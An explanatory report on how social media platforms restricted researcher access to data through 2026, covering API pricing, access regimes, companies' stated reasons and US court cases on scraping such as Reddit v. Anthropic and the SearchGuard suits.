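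Reddit announced in April 2023 that it would charge for heavy use of its API. Fortune (2023) reported that Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, said researchers and developers of moderation tools would keep free access. In May Reddit cut off the archive Pushshift, saying it had broken the API terms. Pushshift later reopened, but only to moderators whom Reddit had approved. Pushshift's older files still circulate as torrents, which users download from one another, so researchers can study Reddit activity from before the cut-off more easily than later activity.

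The charges began on 1 July, at 24 cents per 1,000 requests above a free limit. They fell hardest on third-party apps, which people used to read Reddit in place of the company's own. Apollo, an iPhone app, was among the best known. Its developer, Christian Selig, said that it had made 7 billion requests in the previous month. At Reddit's price the bill would have been:

- 7,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 × $0.24 = $1,680,000 a month
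- $1,680,000 × 12 = $20,160,000 a year

Selig estimated that a typical user made 344 requests a day, which would cost about $2.50 a month. An app could conceivably have charged users that much, but Selig had about a month between learning the price and having to pay it, and many users had already bought a year's subscription. Apollo closed rather than pay. According to *Reddit Rehab* (2025), it was one of six apps that shut down on 1 July, after protests in which thousands of subreddits went private.

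The same price was a much smaller obstacle to anyone collecting posts in bulk. *Navigating the Post-API Dilemma* (2024) puts the cost of a million Reddit posts at $240, but that assumes one request for each post. At 100 posts per request, the cost would be $2.40, and collecting all of Pushshift's comments would take 56 million requests and cost about $13,400. An app can't make the same saving because it sends a separate request nearly every time somebody opens a thread. The new price made rival apps unaffordable but would have been a small expense for a company copying the archive. The obstacle to bulk copying was Reddit's control over who could have a key and what they could do with the data.

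### CrowdTangle, 2024

Meta, Facebook's parent company, closed CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, covers public posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The Library includes comments, which CrowdTangle lacked, but fewer people can use it. CrowdTangle was open to newsrooms, whereas the Library accepts applications only from researchers at academic and non-profit institutions.

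CrowdTangle's users could download their results. In a 2026 article with Vodden, Bruns describes the Library as a "clean room" with no connection to the open web, where researchers use the tools provided and can take away only summary statistics or a small subset of the data. This design protects the people who wrote the posts, because a leak is much less likely when nobody has a private copy. But it also lets Meta decide which analyses are possible, and researchers who lose access lose the data too.

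When Freelon and colleagues wrote, the Library also hid groups and accounts below a threshold of 15,000 to 25,000 members. In *The Data Transparency Crisis*, NetLab UFRJ, a laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, says the Library performs poorly and its approval process is arbitrary.

### Terms at X and Reddit in late 2026

X, as Twitter has been called since July 2023, dropped its fixed API plans in 2026. The plans had cost $200 and $5,000 a month, according to *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (Duong, 2026). Developers now buy credit in advance and spend it as they use the API. In July 2026, X listed prices of half a cent for each post and one cent for each user profile or entry in a list of followers. X charges once for a post that a developer fetches twice in a day.

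The new prices favour small projects. A student who wants 10,000 posts pays $50, half the 2023 price, and needs no subscription. A million posts still cost $5,000. By late November X had raised the monthly cap for pay-per-use customers from 2 million posts to 3 million, which limits their spending on posts to $15,000 a month. For larger volumes and the full live stream, X offers contracts at prices it negotiates with each customer, according to its *Enterprise API pricing and custom plans*. NetLab estimated that one collection would cost $72,500 at the 2026 rates, and found that the cap at the time made it impossible.

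Reddit's *Responsible Builder Policy* requires anyone, including researchers and moderators, to get explicit approval before collecting data through the API. Approved free users get 100 requests a minute, according to *Reddit API Rate Limits in 2026*, a page from Data365, which sells an alternative. That is more than the 60 a minute allowed in 2022, but it doesn't help newcomers who can't get approval. Lane (2026), in *Reddit Closed Its API*, wanted only read access to a handful of developer subreddits in late October and ended up advising developers to look elsewhere.

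Reddit had set 31 October as the last day for new requests. *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (Rijo, 2026) reports that from 12 January 2027 Reddit will remove apps that have not registered or answered its messages, and that in March it will close public access for everyone else. Developers can move to Devvit, Reddit's platform for apps that run inside Reddit on its terms, or negotiate a commercial agreement, for which Reddit publishes no price. About 14,000 apps had registered by early October.

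In August a Reddit administrator wrote that the company would "continue to support limited public API access" and would restrict new requests gradually. Eight weeks later, Reddit had set an end date for that access. Developers who had planned around the August post had done nothing wrong, but they had no contract guaranteeing access.

Reddit also scheduled its RSS feeds to end on 13 November. Any program could read these lists of new posts without a key. Moderators can get alerts through a Devvit app instead, but everyone else has no replacement.

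### Four official kinds of access

Freelon and colleagues sort official access into four regimes:

- **Laissez-faire API:** anyone can register and collect public posts free, within rate limits.
- **Academic API:** access is free, but only approved researchers can have it.
- **Academic walled garden:** approved researchers must work inside an environment that the platform controls.
- **Pay-to-play API:** the platform sells access.

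A fifth category, unofficial methods, includes scraping. A platform can run several access regimes at once, as Twitter did in 2022 with its free streams, academic API and paid plans. In late 2026, the main platforms fall into these categories roughly as follows.

| Platform | Regime | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| X | Pay-to-play | Credit; Enterprise contract above 3 million posts a month |
| Facebook, Instagram, Threads | Academic walled garden | Approval, then work inside the Content Library |
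| TikTok | Academic API, with a walled garden for non-profits | Approval; US and European Economic Area only |
| YouTube | Laissez-faire for small amounts, academic API for large ones | Daily quota, or a research topic that YouTube approves |
| Reddit | Laissez-faire for existing approved users until March 2027 | Then Devvit or a commercial agreement |
| Bluesky | Laissez-faire | None for public posts |

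*Social-HUMINT* (2026) finds that TikTok has no general API for public data and that academics who apply to its research API must show independence, disclose their funding and pass an ethical review. Approved researchers can download up to 100,000 records a day, according to Freelon and colleagues, but they must keep refreshing the data and delete whatever has become inaccessible, so their datasets shrink after collection.

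YouTube's terms allow researchers to use its data only "for research on topics approved by YouTube". Tech Policy Press' *Policy is urgently necessary to enable social media research* criticises this rule for letting companies decide what is worth studying. Platforms have some reason to screen applicants, given how Cambridge Analytica got its data, but they could do that by checking who the applicants are and how they will store the data, without approving their topics.

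Freelon and colleagues judged Reddit's developer terms the friendliest to researchers of the six platforms they compared, but Reddit's position has changed the most since they published. After March 2027 it will be closest to the pay-to-play regime. Devvit does not fit any of the four regimes, because it is open to ordinary developers but keeps their software on Reddit's platform.

Bluesky, a newer network that resembles early Twitter, sends all its public posts to anyone who connects. Bastos notes that researchers cannot filter the main stream by keyword or account, so they must either download several terabytes a day and sort through them or use a smaller version of the feed.

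When no form of official access suits a project, researchers scrape the platform's web pages. Bastos doubts that scraping can replace an API, because it is slow and a web page shows less about each post than an API returns. Freelon and colleagues still want platforms and courts to accept scraping, since platforms can end any form of official access whenever they choose.

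## The reasons companies give for closing access

Companies can cancel a researcher's access at any time without explaining why, but most large platforms have given reasons for closing access. They say that closure protects users' privacy, that automated traffic costs too much to serve, or that AI companies should pay for data they profit from. Some also keep the data for their own AI models. There is evidence for each of these reasons, but several platforms sell posts to some buyers while refusing the same posts to researchers, and a good reason for closure has to be consistent with this difference in treatment.

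### Privacy, and what Cambridge Analytica obtained

Some platforms cite privacy, arguing that bulk collection takes people's information to places they did not expect and that nobody can reliably get the copies back, so fewer programs should be allowed to collect it. Facebook based its case for its 2018 restrictions on the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

In 2013 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, created a personality quiz called "thisisyourdigitallife". By Facebook's first count, about 270,000 people logged in to it with their Facebook accounts. The quiz used the Graph API's "friends permissions" to collect their friends' public profiles, birthdays, current cities and page likes, unless a friend had changed the relevant privacy settings. A small number of quiz-takers also gave it access to their messages. Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people were affected,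 or roughly 320 for each quiz-taker in its first count.

Kogan's company passed the data to the firm behind Cambridge Analytica, which wanted to predict voters' personalities from the pages they liked. Facebook's terms forbade the transfer. Facebook learned of it from The Guardian in December 2015, demanded that everyone involved delete the data, and accepted written assurances that they had. In March 2018 The New York Times and The Observer reported that copies still existed.

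Both premises therefore hold in this case, but the conclusion is weaker because Cambridge Analytica got its data through the friends permissions, not by collecting public posts. Facebook had designed those permissions and had already withdrawn them by 2018. The 2018 restrictions limited access to the public pages and groups that most researchers studied.

Even public posts carry privacy risks. Someone who collects everything one Reddit account has written may learn the author's illness, employer and home town, though each comment was harmless on its own. Rules on storing and publishing the data can reduce that risk without ending collection.

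Facebook has also applied the privacy argument too broadly. In August 2021 it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising through a browser extension that volunteers had installed. Facebook cited privacy and its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator. A senior FTC official replied in a public letter that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

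### The cost of automated traffic

One reason companies give is the cost of serving automated requests, since programs can request pages far faster than people can. Elon Musk gave this reason on 1 July 2023, when Twitter limited how many posts each account could read in a day, at first to 600 for most people without a paid subscription. Musk said that several hundred organisations were scraping the site so aggressively that it affected ordinary users, but he published no figures to support this.

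Better evidence comes from Wikipedia, which has stayed open. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth it used for images and video had grown by half since January 2024, largely because of scrapers. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic. People tend to read the same popular pages, which the Foundation keeps on servers close to readers. Crawlers also read obscure pages, which have to come from its main data centres, at greater expense.

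The cost of serving programs can be serious for a charity or a small forum, but it seems less likely to have been the deciding reason for Reddit. Reddit's gross margin was 91.5% in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*). That left about $76 million of the quarter's $895 million in revenue for all direct costs, including hosting for both human readers and programs.

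Reddit's API price was also well above what the image host Imgur charged for a similar service. In 2023 Selig, Apollo's developer, calculated that 50 million requests would cost $12,000 at Reddit's price, and said that Imgur charged him $166 for the same number. Any difference between the two companies' costs is probably too small to explain a 72-fold difference in price.

A platform can also save money by being more open. People who download Pushshift's old files as torrents cost Reddit nothing, whereas anyone who collects the same comments through the API uses Reddit's servers. For years, Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, also published a complete copy of its posts every few months. Most academic studies do not need data fresher than such files provide. An AI search engine that needs this morning's comments does, and a platform can reasonably charge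 for that access or slow it down.

### Payment from AI companies

In April 2023, when Reddit announced its API charges, Steve Huffman said that its data was valuable and that Reddit did not need to give that value to some of the world's largest companies for free. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. AI companies earn money from models trained on the posts.
2. The posts make those models better.
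3. The platform is the party that AI companies should pay.
4. AI companies will pay only if they cannot take the posts for free.

Few people dispute that AI companies earn money from their models. Reddit tells investors that its content is "a foundational part" of how many leading language models were trained. Reddit stands to gain from that description, and whether companies will pay for its posts does not show how much the posts contributed to training.

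AI companies are willing to pay for Reddit's data. Google agreed in early 2024 to a deal that reportedly costs it $60 million a year, and OpenAI signed a similar one that May. Before its stock-market listing in March 2024, Reddit disclosed that the licensing contracts it had signed in January were worth a total of $203 million, with terms of two to three years.

Reddit reports the money in its accounts as "other revenue", which covers all revenue except advertising. The annual figures below come from Reddit's *3. Revenue* (2026), a note to its 2025 accounts, and the quarterly figures come from Rijo.

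| Period | Other revenue | Total revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $15.2 million | $804.0 million | 1.9% |
| 2024 | $114.7 million | $1,300.2 million | 8.8% |
| 2025 | $140.0 million | $2,202.5 million | 6.4% |
| July to September 2026 | $48 million | $895.0 million | 5.4% |

According to PPC Land's *reddit reaches 116 million daily users with 585m revenue in q3*, this line of Reddit's revenue also includes premium subscriptions, so licensing contributed at most 5.4% of revenue in the latest quarter. If everything else in the line stayed near its 2023 size, licensing brought in about $100 million in 2024 and $125 million in 2025. Those estimates fit the reported deals, since two contracts at $60 million a year would produce $120 million annually. At the end of 2025, Reddit expected $118.9 million in 2026 from long-term contracts, mainly for content licensing.

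The jump between 2023 and 2024 is good evidence that AI companies pay when a platform can credibly refuse them. Google is also paying for permission to use Reddit's posts and for a steady supply of new ones, as well as for the use of its servers. Fischer reports that the site has more than 27 billion posts and comments. Collecting all of them at the API's listed price, with 100 items per request, would cost about $65,000. Google's reported fee is more than 900 times that amount.

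Reddit still depends heavily on advertising, and the future of its licensing revenue is uncertain. At the end of 2025 it had only $24.8 million of licensing revenue under contract for 2027. The Stochastic Parrot's *If Reddit Is the Gas of the AI Industry* (2026), a machine-written analysis of the company's filings, finds that nearly all the contract value comes from two partners and that Reddit warns it may have to renew on worse terms. In July 2026 Reddit's shares fell on reports that it would not extend its Google deal, according to International Business Times' *Reddit Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google* (2026). Reddit then announced no new licensing agreements in its next earnings report, and its shares dropped 21%, their worst fall ever, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026), even though sales had risen 61%. Investors evidently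 expect a lot from licensing, which gives Reddit's managers a strong reason to limit free copies of its data.

The platform may also lose readers to AI products, because fewer people open a thread if a chatbot has summarised it. Reddit told shareholders in October that visits from search engines had fallen "meaningfully" and that its daily users could drop by a low double-digit percentage in the fourth quarter. But Huffman told Fischer that more than 80% of the money Reddit makes from its users comes from the app and people who are logged in, so the visitors it is losing are its least valuable ones.

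The weakest premise is that the platform should be the one paid. Reddit's users wrote the posts, and volunteers moderate most of them. The Stochastic Parrot found no mention in Reddit's filings of any arrangement that shares licensing money with either group. Reddit can answer that it pays for the site and that its users agreed to let it license what they write. Their agreement gives Reddit a legal right to sell the posts, but it doesn't establish that Reddit deserves all the money.

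Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, argued in 2023 that AI companies should compensate communities like Stack Overflow so that it could reinvest in them. The company announced partnerships with Google in February 2024 and with OpenAI that May, without publishing the prices. Yet its users publish their answers under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy them, even commercially, if they credit the author and share adapted versions under the same terms. Stack Overflow can therefore charge for a fast, well-organised feed of the answers, but not for permission to use them under that licence.

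In 2024 Stack Overflow also moved its free bulk files behind a login and asked people downloading them to confirm that they would not use the files to train a large language model. The Creative Commons licence contains no such condition. Stack Overflow's best complaint against AI companies is that chatbot answers usually omit the names of the people who worked them out, a problem that paying Stack Overflow would not solve.

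### Data for the company's own models

X and Meta build their own AI models, and posts are useful for training them. Rivals could train on copies just as well, and companies do not normally have to supply their competitors. Given this, a platform can reasonably refuse to let other AI companies train on its data.

In June 2025, X changed its developer agreement to forbid anyone from using its API or its content "to fine-tune or train a foundation or frontier model", meaning the large general-purpose models that companies such as OpenAI sell. Musk's AI company xAI, which had bought X that March, trains its Grok models on X posts. X's privacy policy had allowed AI training since September 2023, and in July 2024 users discovered a setting, switched on by default, that let X use what they wrote to train Grok. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises X for the European Union, took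 the company to court, and X agreed to stop using Europeans' public posts that it had processed for Grok between 7 May and 1 August 2024.

Meta began training on public posts and comments by users in the European Union on 27 May 2025. It said its models needed European material to understand local dialects and humour. Meta had planned to start a year earlier but paused at the Irish regulator's request. The training also covers what people type to Meta's AI assistant but excludes private messages and the accounts of under-18s. People had to submit a form to opt out. A German consumer group sought an injunction, but the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused it four days before training began.

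Reddit uses its posts on a smaller scale. It tells investors that models it built and trained in-house help with moderation, translation and introducing new users to the site.

Commercial rivalry is a good explanation for X's ban on using its data to train AI models, but it explains little else that X has done. A sociologist counting insults aimed at members of parliament does not compete with Grok. The risk that data sold for research might end up in a rival's training set would justify X's cap on volume, but charging students the same half a cent per post as a hedge fund does nothing to prevent such leaks.

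Training on users' posts also weakens the privacy argument, since the company is using people's words for a purpose that many of them did not expect. Meta released its Llama 4 model for anyone to download in April 2025, and stated in the documentation that the training data included public posts from Facebook and Instagram. A model is not a copy of its training data, but language models can repeat passages they have memorised, so it would be only partly true for Meta to argue that the posts never leave its hands.

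### The same posts, sold and refused

MediaPost reports that Reddit will keep its existing agreements when it ends public access to its API. Google and OpenAI will then be able to get posts for as long as their contracts last, while a university without a commercial agreement will not be able to collect them through the API.

In an October 2026 post quoted in Rijo (2026), *Reddit plans to make logins the norm after 20 years*, Reddit CEO Steve Huffman wrote that the company's commercial deals "come with guardrails" and let it decide what buyers may use the data for and how they present it. Scrapers accept no such limits. Reddit has some means of making licensees obey its ban on using deleted posts, because they have signed a contract, have something to lose if Reddit ends it, and can receive notice when a user deletes a post.

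The need to remove deleted posts is a good reason to prefer licensees to anonymous scrapers, but not to prefer AI companies to researchers, who can also sign contracts. Twitter and TikTok both included deletion rules in their terms for academics, and a researcher can comply by deleting a row from a table. Removing a post from a trained model is much harder, so if deletion is the concern, AI training is the riskier use to permit.

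Reddit could fairly cite the Kogan case as a warning about researchers, because Kogan was an academic, his company broke its contract, and Facebook's demand for deletion failed. But the warning applies at least as strongly to large companies holding far more data. Regulators have not assumed that licence deals are safe either. In March 2024, Reddit disclosed an FTC inquiry into its sale and licensing of users' posts for AI training, according to giga.law's *FTC Opens Inquiry Into Reddit's Sharing of User-Generated Content for AI*.

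Reddit's wish to be paid for its data is a better reason for closing access than privacy. A company can refuse to give away what it sells, and copies made for research can reach AI developers, as Pushshift's files reached the Dolma team. Reddit therefore has grounds to stop publishing unrestricted copies. It has much weaker grounds for refusing a named university team that agrees to keep the data private and not to train commercial models on it.

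X forbids training large AI models on the data it sells, a straightforward business decision because X has its own model to protect. Privacy does little to explain its other rules, since anyone who buys credit can collect profiles and lists of followers. X does not refuse researchers outright, but its prices shut out most who need millions of posts. X cannot justify those prices as a way to charge AI companies for training data, because it bans that use.

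Meta's privacy argument is the strongest of the three. The company has no known deal to sell its users' posts for AI training, and its Content Library makes leaks less likely. But privacy does not explain why Meta shut newsrooms out when it closed CrowdTangle, which covered only public posts.

Critics suspect that companies also close access to prevent unwelcome findings, a motive the companies do not state. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, argue that technology companies control the data that could justify regulating them and so have an incentive to withhold it. They cite internal documents, leaked by the former employee Frances Haugen, in which Facebook researchers had studied Instagram's harmful effects on teenagers' mental health. The documents are evidence that Facebook kept unwelcome findings private, not that it closed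 an API to prevent them. The history of CrowdTangle is closer to direct evidence. The New York Times reported in 2021 that Facebook executives had clashed over the tool, whose data showed right-wing commentators getting very high engagement, and that the company had broken up the team running it. Meta closed CrowdTangle three years later and presented the Content Library as a better replacement.

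## The legal power to forbid copying public posts

A platform can cancel an API key at any time, but a scraper does not need one. To stop someone from copying its public pages, a platform has to block the scraper or win a lawsuit, and most platforms have a weaker case in court because they do not own the posts.

### Who owns a post

Whoever writes something original automatically owns the copyright in it. A person who wrote a long answer to the *Rogue One* question on r/AskReddit holds the copyright in that answer. The question, which is only ten ordinary words, probably has no copyright.

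According to Rijo (2026), in *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal*, Reddit's user agreement leaves ownership of posts with users and gives Reddit a free, worldwide and irrevocable licence to use them and to pass that right on to others. Reddit can therefore sell Google the right to use the posts. But the licence is non-exclusive, and in the United States only the owner of a copyright or an exclusive licensee can sue for infringement. Reddit can therefore sue for infringement only over what its own staff have written, which is tens of thousands of the site's more than 27 billion posts and comments.

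The users could sue, but few would find it worthwhile. An American author must register the copyright before suing and usually cannot claim fixed damages for copying that began before registration. An AI company would also plead fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Two federal judges accepted this defence in June 2025 for training models on books, although one did not extend it to the developer's library of pirated copies.

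Platforms have therefore sued under laws that protect computers, contracts and digital locks.

### Computer access: hiQ v. LinkedIn

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 US anti-hacking law, lets a company sue anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", obtains information and causes a loss of at least $5,000 in a year. Platforms argued that a letter telling a scraper to stop was enough to make its later visits unauthorised.

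LinkedIn, a networking site for professionals, sent such a letter in 2017 to hiQ Labs, which collected public profiles and sold employers estimates of which staff were likely to leave. hiQ sued to keep its access and won a preliminary injunction. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, upheld the injunction in 2019. The Supreme Court then told the court to reconsider in light of *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which compared authorisation to a gate that is either up or down. In April 2022 the Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction again. The judges doubted that anyone could visit a public page without authorisation, because such a page has no gate.

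That ruling was preliminary, does not bind courts in other parts of the country and covers only pages that load without a login. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit had already decided that a company broke the same law by collecting data from behind Facebook's login after Facebook told it to stop, even though users had given the company their passwords. A platform that moves its posts behind a login therefore gains a legal means of stopping copying as well as a technical one. This is one effect of the change Reddit announced in 2026.

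### Contract: Meta v. Bright Data

A platform that sues for breach of contract must show that the scraper agreed to its terms, that the terms forbade the scraping and that the breach harmed the platform. People who open an account agree by clicking a button. Visitors who never log in may not have seen the terms, and American courts generally hold them to the contract only if they knew of it or could hardly have missed it.

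hiQ lost on this ground. It had agreed to LinkedIn's terms, and its contractors had used fake profiles to see pages behind the login. In November 2022 Judge Edward Chen ruled that LinkedIn's user agreement prohibited both the scraping and the fake profiles. A month later hiQ, which had all but closed, accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn.

The same judge ruled against Meta in January 2024. Meta had sued Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped data and scraping tools, for copying public pages on Facebook and Instagram. Bright Data had held accounts on both services, but Chen read Meta's terms as covering what people do as users, so they did not prevent anyone from scraping public pages while logged out. Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had scraped from behind a login, and dropped the case a month later.

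The need to show harm has protected at least one research group. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning organisation, scraped posts for its reports on hate speech, and X sued it for advertising revenue that X said it had lost because of the reports. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the suit in March 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for what it had published. X appealed.

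A company can reduce these difficulties by rewriting its terms. In November 2024 X added a clause that charges anyone who views more than a million posts in a day $15,000 per million, three times what X now charges for a million posts through its API. The clause means X does not have to prove a loss, but X would still need to show that the scraper had agreed to it.

### Trespass: X v. Bright Data

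Trespass to chattels is interference with somebody's movable property, which can include a server. In California, the owner must show that the interference actually impaired the property. The state's supreme court ruled in 2003 that a former Intel employee had not trespassed by sending unwanted emails to thousands of the company's staff, because the messages did not slow or damage its computers.

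X sued Bright Data in 2023, and Judge William Alsup dismissed its first attempt in May 2024 because it alleged damage to its servers without supporting facts. X then supplied figures, and Alsup let the trespass claim proceed that November, summarising them in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (Alsup, 2024). According to X, scrapers made up only 3 to 5% of its total traffic, but 10 to 20% at some moments and 99% of requests to some parts of the site. For example, human readers requested Elon Musk's posts, while scrapers made nearly all requests for his public profile information. Because separate groups of servers handle different kinds of request, some could fail while others sat idle. X said it bought 10 to 20% more capacity than it would otherwise need, at a cost of more than $100 million a year.

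These numbers are the best support yet for Musk's complaint about scrapers in 2023, but they are only X's allegations, which a judge has to assume are true at that stage of a case. They also concern industrial-scale scraping. A student who slowly collects a few thousand pages would not impair anything, so trespass law gives platforms little power over small research projects.

### When copyright law overrides a platform's claims

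Contract and trespass are matters of state law, and a state may not create its own version of copyright. Under section 301 of the federal Copyright Act, a court must throw out, or "pre-empt", a state-law claim that meets two conditions:

1. The material is of a kind that copyright covers, such as writing or photographs.
2. The right that the plaintiff asserts is equivalent to one that copyright gives, such as the right to control copying.

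A claim does not meet the second condition if the plaintiff must prove an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. For example, a claim that the defendant overloaded the plaintiff's servers has such an element, but a claim that the defendant copied posts is a copyright claim whatever the plaintiff calls it. Claims for unjust enrichment, which seek to recover a defendant's unfair gain, often fail because the alleged gain comes from copying. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed one for that reason in December 2025 in the publisher Ziff Davis's suit against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis’ Copyright Lawsuit* (2025).

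Judges disagree more about contracts. Some follow a 1996 appeal ruling about a telephone directory on CD-ROM, which held that contracts differ in kind from copyright because a contract binds only those who accept it, while copyright binds everyone. But in 2022 a federal appeals court in New York rejected a contract claim by Genius, a song lyrics website that accused Google of copying its transcriptions. Like a social media platform, Genius did not own the copyright in the words it wanted to protect.

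Alsup went further when he dismissed X's scraping claims in May 2024. X disclaimed ownership of users' posts, which spared it the legal burdens of a publisher, but used its terms to exclude others as an owner would. Alsup called this "alchemy". He found that X's terms interfered with users' right to let others copy their posts, the public's right to make fair use of them, and the free circulation of facts, which copyright does not protect. He suggested that a claim based on users' privacy might survive.

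### Reddit v. Anthropic

Reddit has so far had more success than X with state-law claims. It sued Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, in a San Francisco state court on 4 June 2025. Reddit alleged that Anthropic's bots had scraped its posts to train Claude. It sued for breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass to chattels, interference with Reddit's contracts with its users, and unfair competition, but not for copyright infringement.

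Anthropic moved the case to federal court on 3 July 2025, arguing that Reddit's complaint was really about copying. Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent it back to state court. She signed the order on 28 March 2026 and the court entered it on 30 March, according to *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026). Accounts of the case therefore give both dates.

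Thompson agreed with Anthropic on the first condition, since Reddit's threads are the kind of material that copyright covers. On the second, she found an extra element in every claim. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) explains that the user agreement restricts how visitors may access posts and forbids conduct that strains Reddit's systems. Reddit also alleged that Anthropic bypassed measures protecting the privacy it had promised its users. In its unfair-competition claim, Reddit accused Anthropic of dishonesty, saying the company had publicly promised to obey robots.txt and then ignored it.

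Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims* (2026) treats the order as a sign that pre-emption may not shield AI companies from such suits, but the sign is rather weak. Thompson was deciding which court should hear the case, and federal judges must resolve doubts about that in favour of the state court. Parts of her order read like findings of fact, including a statement that Reddit's user agreement binds Anthropic, but they rest on Reddit's allegations. In late September Rijo reported that Anthropic had not yet had to answer those allegations on the merits. The company can probably raise pre-emption again as a defence in state court.

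Alsup and Thompson sit in the same federal district but took nearly opposite views of a platform enforcing its terms against a scraper. Part of the difference is that Reddit accused Anthropic of breaking promises and ignoring users' deletions as well as copying. But any platform's lawyers could draft a similar complaint, so if state judges follow Thompson, platforms will be able to avoid pre-emption easily.

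### Section 1201, the law against breaking digital locks

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 contains a ban, in section 1201, that Congress aimed at people who broke the encryption on DVDs and software. It prohibits getting past a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, and also prohibits supplying tools for the purpose. It attracts platforms for two reasons. Anyone whom a violation injures may sue, so the plaintiff need not own the work, and because the ban is federal law, the Copyright Act does not pre-empt it. To win, a platform must show that:

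- the measure protects at least some works that are under copyright;
- it controls access to them in its normal operation;
- it does so with the authority of the copyright owners;
- the defendant got around it, or supplied the means;
- the platform suffered an injury as a result.

A robots.txt file does not qualify, because it does not control access. Stein also ruled on this in the Ziff Davis case, the first such ruling in a copyright suit over AI, according to Barry Sookman's blog (2025). A system that tests each visitor and blocks automated programs is more likely to qualify.

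Damages for violating section 1201 run from $200 to $2,500 per act. In December 2025 Google used the section to sue SerpApi, a Texas company with about 42 employees that sends automated queries to Google and sells the results. SerpApi calculated that it would owe $7.06 trillion at the $200 minimum, based on Google's count of queries, which implies about 35 billion queries. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) puts SerpApi's revenue at "a few million dollars".

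The ban's exceptions for researchers do not help much with social media. The Library of Congress, which reviews exemptions every three years, allows university researchers to break the locks on films and e-books for large-scale analysis, provided their institution has lawfully acquired the copies. Posts on a website would not normally meet that condition.

### SearchGuard in two courts

Google launched SearchGuard in January 2025. When a query arrives from a source that Google does not recognise, SearchGuard sends the browser a challenge, a small program that must report details about the browser and its user. An ordinary browser completes it without the user noticing, but most automated systems cannot, and they get no results. SerpApi disguised its queries as human ones, and Google alleges that it also solved a challenge once and shared the resulting permission with many other machines.

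Reddit has an interest in SearchGuard because Google's results pages quote Reddit posts. In a complaint filed in New York in October 2025, Reddit (2025) alleged that SerpApi and two other scraping firms had opened almost three billion results pages containing Reddit material in two weeks. Reddit also published a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and within hours Perplexity was giving out the post's contents. Perplexity replied in its motion to dismiss that Reddit had not accused it of scraping anything itself, and that neither Reddit nor its users had any authority over how SearchGuard works.

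Courts ruled on the two cases eleven days apart. On 20 July 2026 Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, in California, dismissed Google's suit. Google had said that only some of its results included copyrighted material, and she ruled that SearchGuard does not protect a copyrighted work when the results contain none. Her ruling ended that part of the suit, but she let Google try again over licensed material in its Knowledge Panels, the information boxes beside the results, if it could show that the owners had authorised SearchGuard. PPC Land (2026) reports that Google had given no facts about the terms of its licences.

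On 31 July Judge Paul Engelmayer, in New York, allowed most of Reddit's case against SerpApi and Perplexity to continue. SerpApi had argued that a technical barrier does not control access to a page that any human can read. Engelmayer compared SearchGuard to a door with facial recognition that opens only for residents, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). The comparison is inexact because such a door recognises particular people, while SearchGuard admits any human.

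Engelmayer found that some of the snippets were plausibly creative enough for copyright protection. He also found that users had plausibly authorised SearchGuard through their agreement with Reddit and Reddit's contract with Google, even if nobody had approved it by name. Perplexity could be liable as well as SerpApi, because Reddit alleged that Perplexity ran the queries itself.

He dismissed three of Reddit's claims in the New York case. He rejected the claim about tools that defeat protection against copying because SearchGuard controls only access. He found the other two, unjust enrichment and unfair competition, pre-empted. Four months earlier, Thompson had allowed Reddit to proceed with both kinds of claim on similar allegations.

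| Issue | Google v. SerpApi | Reddit v. SerpApi and Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Can a company that does not own the works sue? | Yes | Yes |
| Is disguising a query a way of getting round the lock? | Yes, as alleged | Yes, as alleged |
| Does the lock protect copyrighted works? | Not where the results contain none | Plausibly, for some Reddit snippets |
| Did the owners authorise it? | Google has not shown this | Plausibly, through Reddit's contracts |

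The July rulings did not conflict. Google had said only that it held licences, while Reddit described what its licence required, so Engelmayer wrote that the Google decision "is not to the contrary" (quoted in Pixel Envy's *SerpApi's Motion to Dismiss Reddit Lawsuit Fails*).

That explanation became harder to maintain in the autumn. Google filed a new complaint on 10 August that relied partly on the same Reddit licence, including a term under which Google must not let others extract the posts and sell them. On 9 November Gonzalez Rogers dismissed this version too, finding that the licence did not show that the owners had authorised SearchGuard. The two judges have reached different conclusions about SearchGuard and the Reddit licence. A higher court could still reconcile them, since Reddit also relied on its agreement with users and owns some of the posts. But neither company can easily show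 that people who posted in public wanted programs kept out. Reddit's privacy policy suggests otherwise, since it tells users that they are directing the company to share their posts publicly and freely.

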